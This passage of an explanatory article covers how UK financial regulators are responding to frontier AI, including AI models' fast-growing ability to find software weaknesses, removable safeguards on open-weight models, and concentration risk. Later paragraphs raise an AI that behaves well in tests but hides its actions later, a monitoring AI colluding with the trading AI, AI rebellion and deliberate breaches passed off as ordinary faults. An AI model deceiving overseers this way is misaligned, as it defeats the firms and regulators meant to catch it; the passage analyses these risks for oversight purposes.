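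Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that the authorities develop their own AI or commission it from domestic suppliers, partly to protect confidential data. A separate model would also be less likely to share a flaw with the systems it supervised. But they doubt that most authorities could afford to build one, and models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes.

### AI that can break into software

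Fixed limits protect the system only while nobody can tamper with them, and AI became much better at finding weaknesses in software during 2026. In one test described by the Bank of England, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes to work out how a program functioned, a task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. The latest models at the time also completed two simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had done. Nobody was defending those networks, so the results don't show that an AI could reliably break into a well-protected bank or clearing house. Developers have released more capable models since.

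The same skills help defenders. By 22 May, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible weaknesses in free, publicly available software, and had reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate.

Faster repairs can also cause more outages. If one software update in 1,000 causes an outage, a bank that installs 100 a month will have an outage about every ten months. If it installed 20 times as many, it would have about two a month. The Bank expects more errors and disruption of this kind even in its most favourable scenario, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers. In its middle scenario, large firms protect themselves well, but an attack on a smaller shared supplier disrupts many of them at once. In its worst scenario, known weaknesses pile up faster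 than firms can fix them, and disruption spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement. More frequent outages would also make a deliberate one harder to recognise.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a further difficulty. The Bank cites evidence that they may be only four to eight months behind the best proprietary models. In its November report, it added that they can be cheaper to run and that users can more easily remove their safeguards, according to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. OpenAI or Anthropic can switch off a misbehaving model for all its customers, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies.

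### What the authorities have asked firms to do

British authorities' first response addressed the threat from human attackers. On 15 May 2026 (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026), the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA published a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The FCA lists five areas for action on its website: boards should understand the risks, and firms should fix weaknesses faster, manage supplier risks, restrict access to their systems and be able to recover quickly. The authorities said they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

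The statement also advises firms to consider automated and AI-based defences that can match the speed of an AI-driven attack. This is reasonable if the attacker is a criminal, because a person can't respond to thousands of attempts a minute. But the authorities don't discuss what a firm should do if its defensive AI is the problem. The Bank does warn in its July report that relying on a handful of AI companies for defence could create a new concentration risk.

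Since then, officials have put more emphasis on many firms failing together. In its July report, the Bank raised the same question about recovery as Breeden's June speech, and said its cyber exercises would probably have to give more weight to disruption at several firms at once. In August, Andrew Bailey, as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told firms and technology suppliers to prepare for such disruption. In its November report, the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services to warn against depending on a single provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Bailey also called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test new models before and after their release.

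The FCA's advice of October 2026 is more useful against a firm's own AI. It says firms should stress-test their systems, keep fallback options and know whether they rely on a single model (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). Firms should also have meaningful human oversight and a clear way for staff to raise problems, which some firms had not arranged before they put AI into use (National Law Review, *AI in UK Financial Services*, 2026). The FCA proposed no new rules, although Sarah Breeden had said in June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (teiss, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*).

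In the joint statement and the July report, the authorities don't ask firms to prepare for an AI that behaves well in tests and hides its actions later, or to keep the AI that watches for trouble separate from the AI that trades or pays. The Bank is mainly concerned that firms can't reliably predict or limit what trading agents do, and that many agents may react alike. The FSB's 12 practices are also for individual firms to adopt, and the FSB can't compel anyone to follow them. That leaves open who would order many firms in several countries to switch off the same model. The Bank asks whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain what trading agents do collectively.

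The FCA has confirmed that firms will have to report serious AI failures and near misses under its existing rules on major incidents, according to Legal 500, and these reports could give some warning of deliberate failures. In Christiano's account, an AI that rebels alone usually fails, so the first attempts might well be small and unsuccessful. If ten firms each reported one, the FCA could see a pattern that no single firm could. But firms might not notice an attempt, or might record an agent's deliberate breach as an ordinary software fault.
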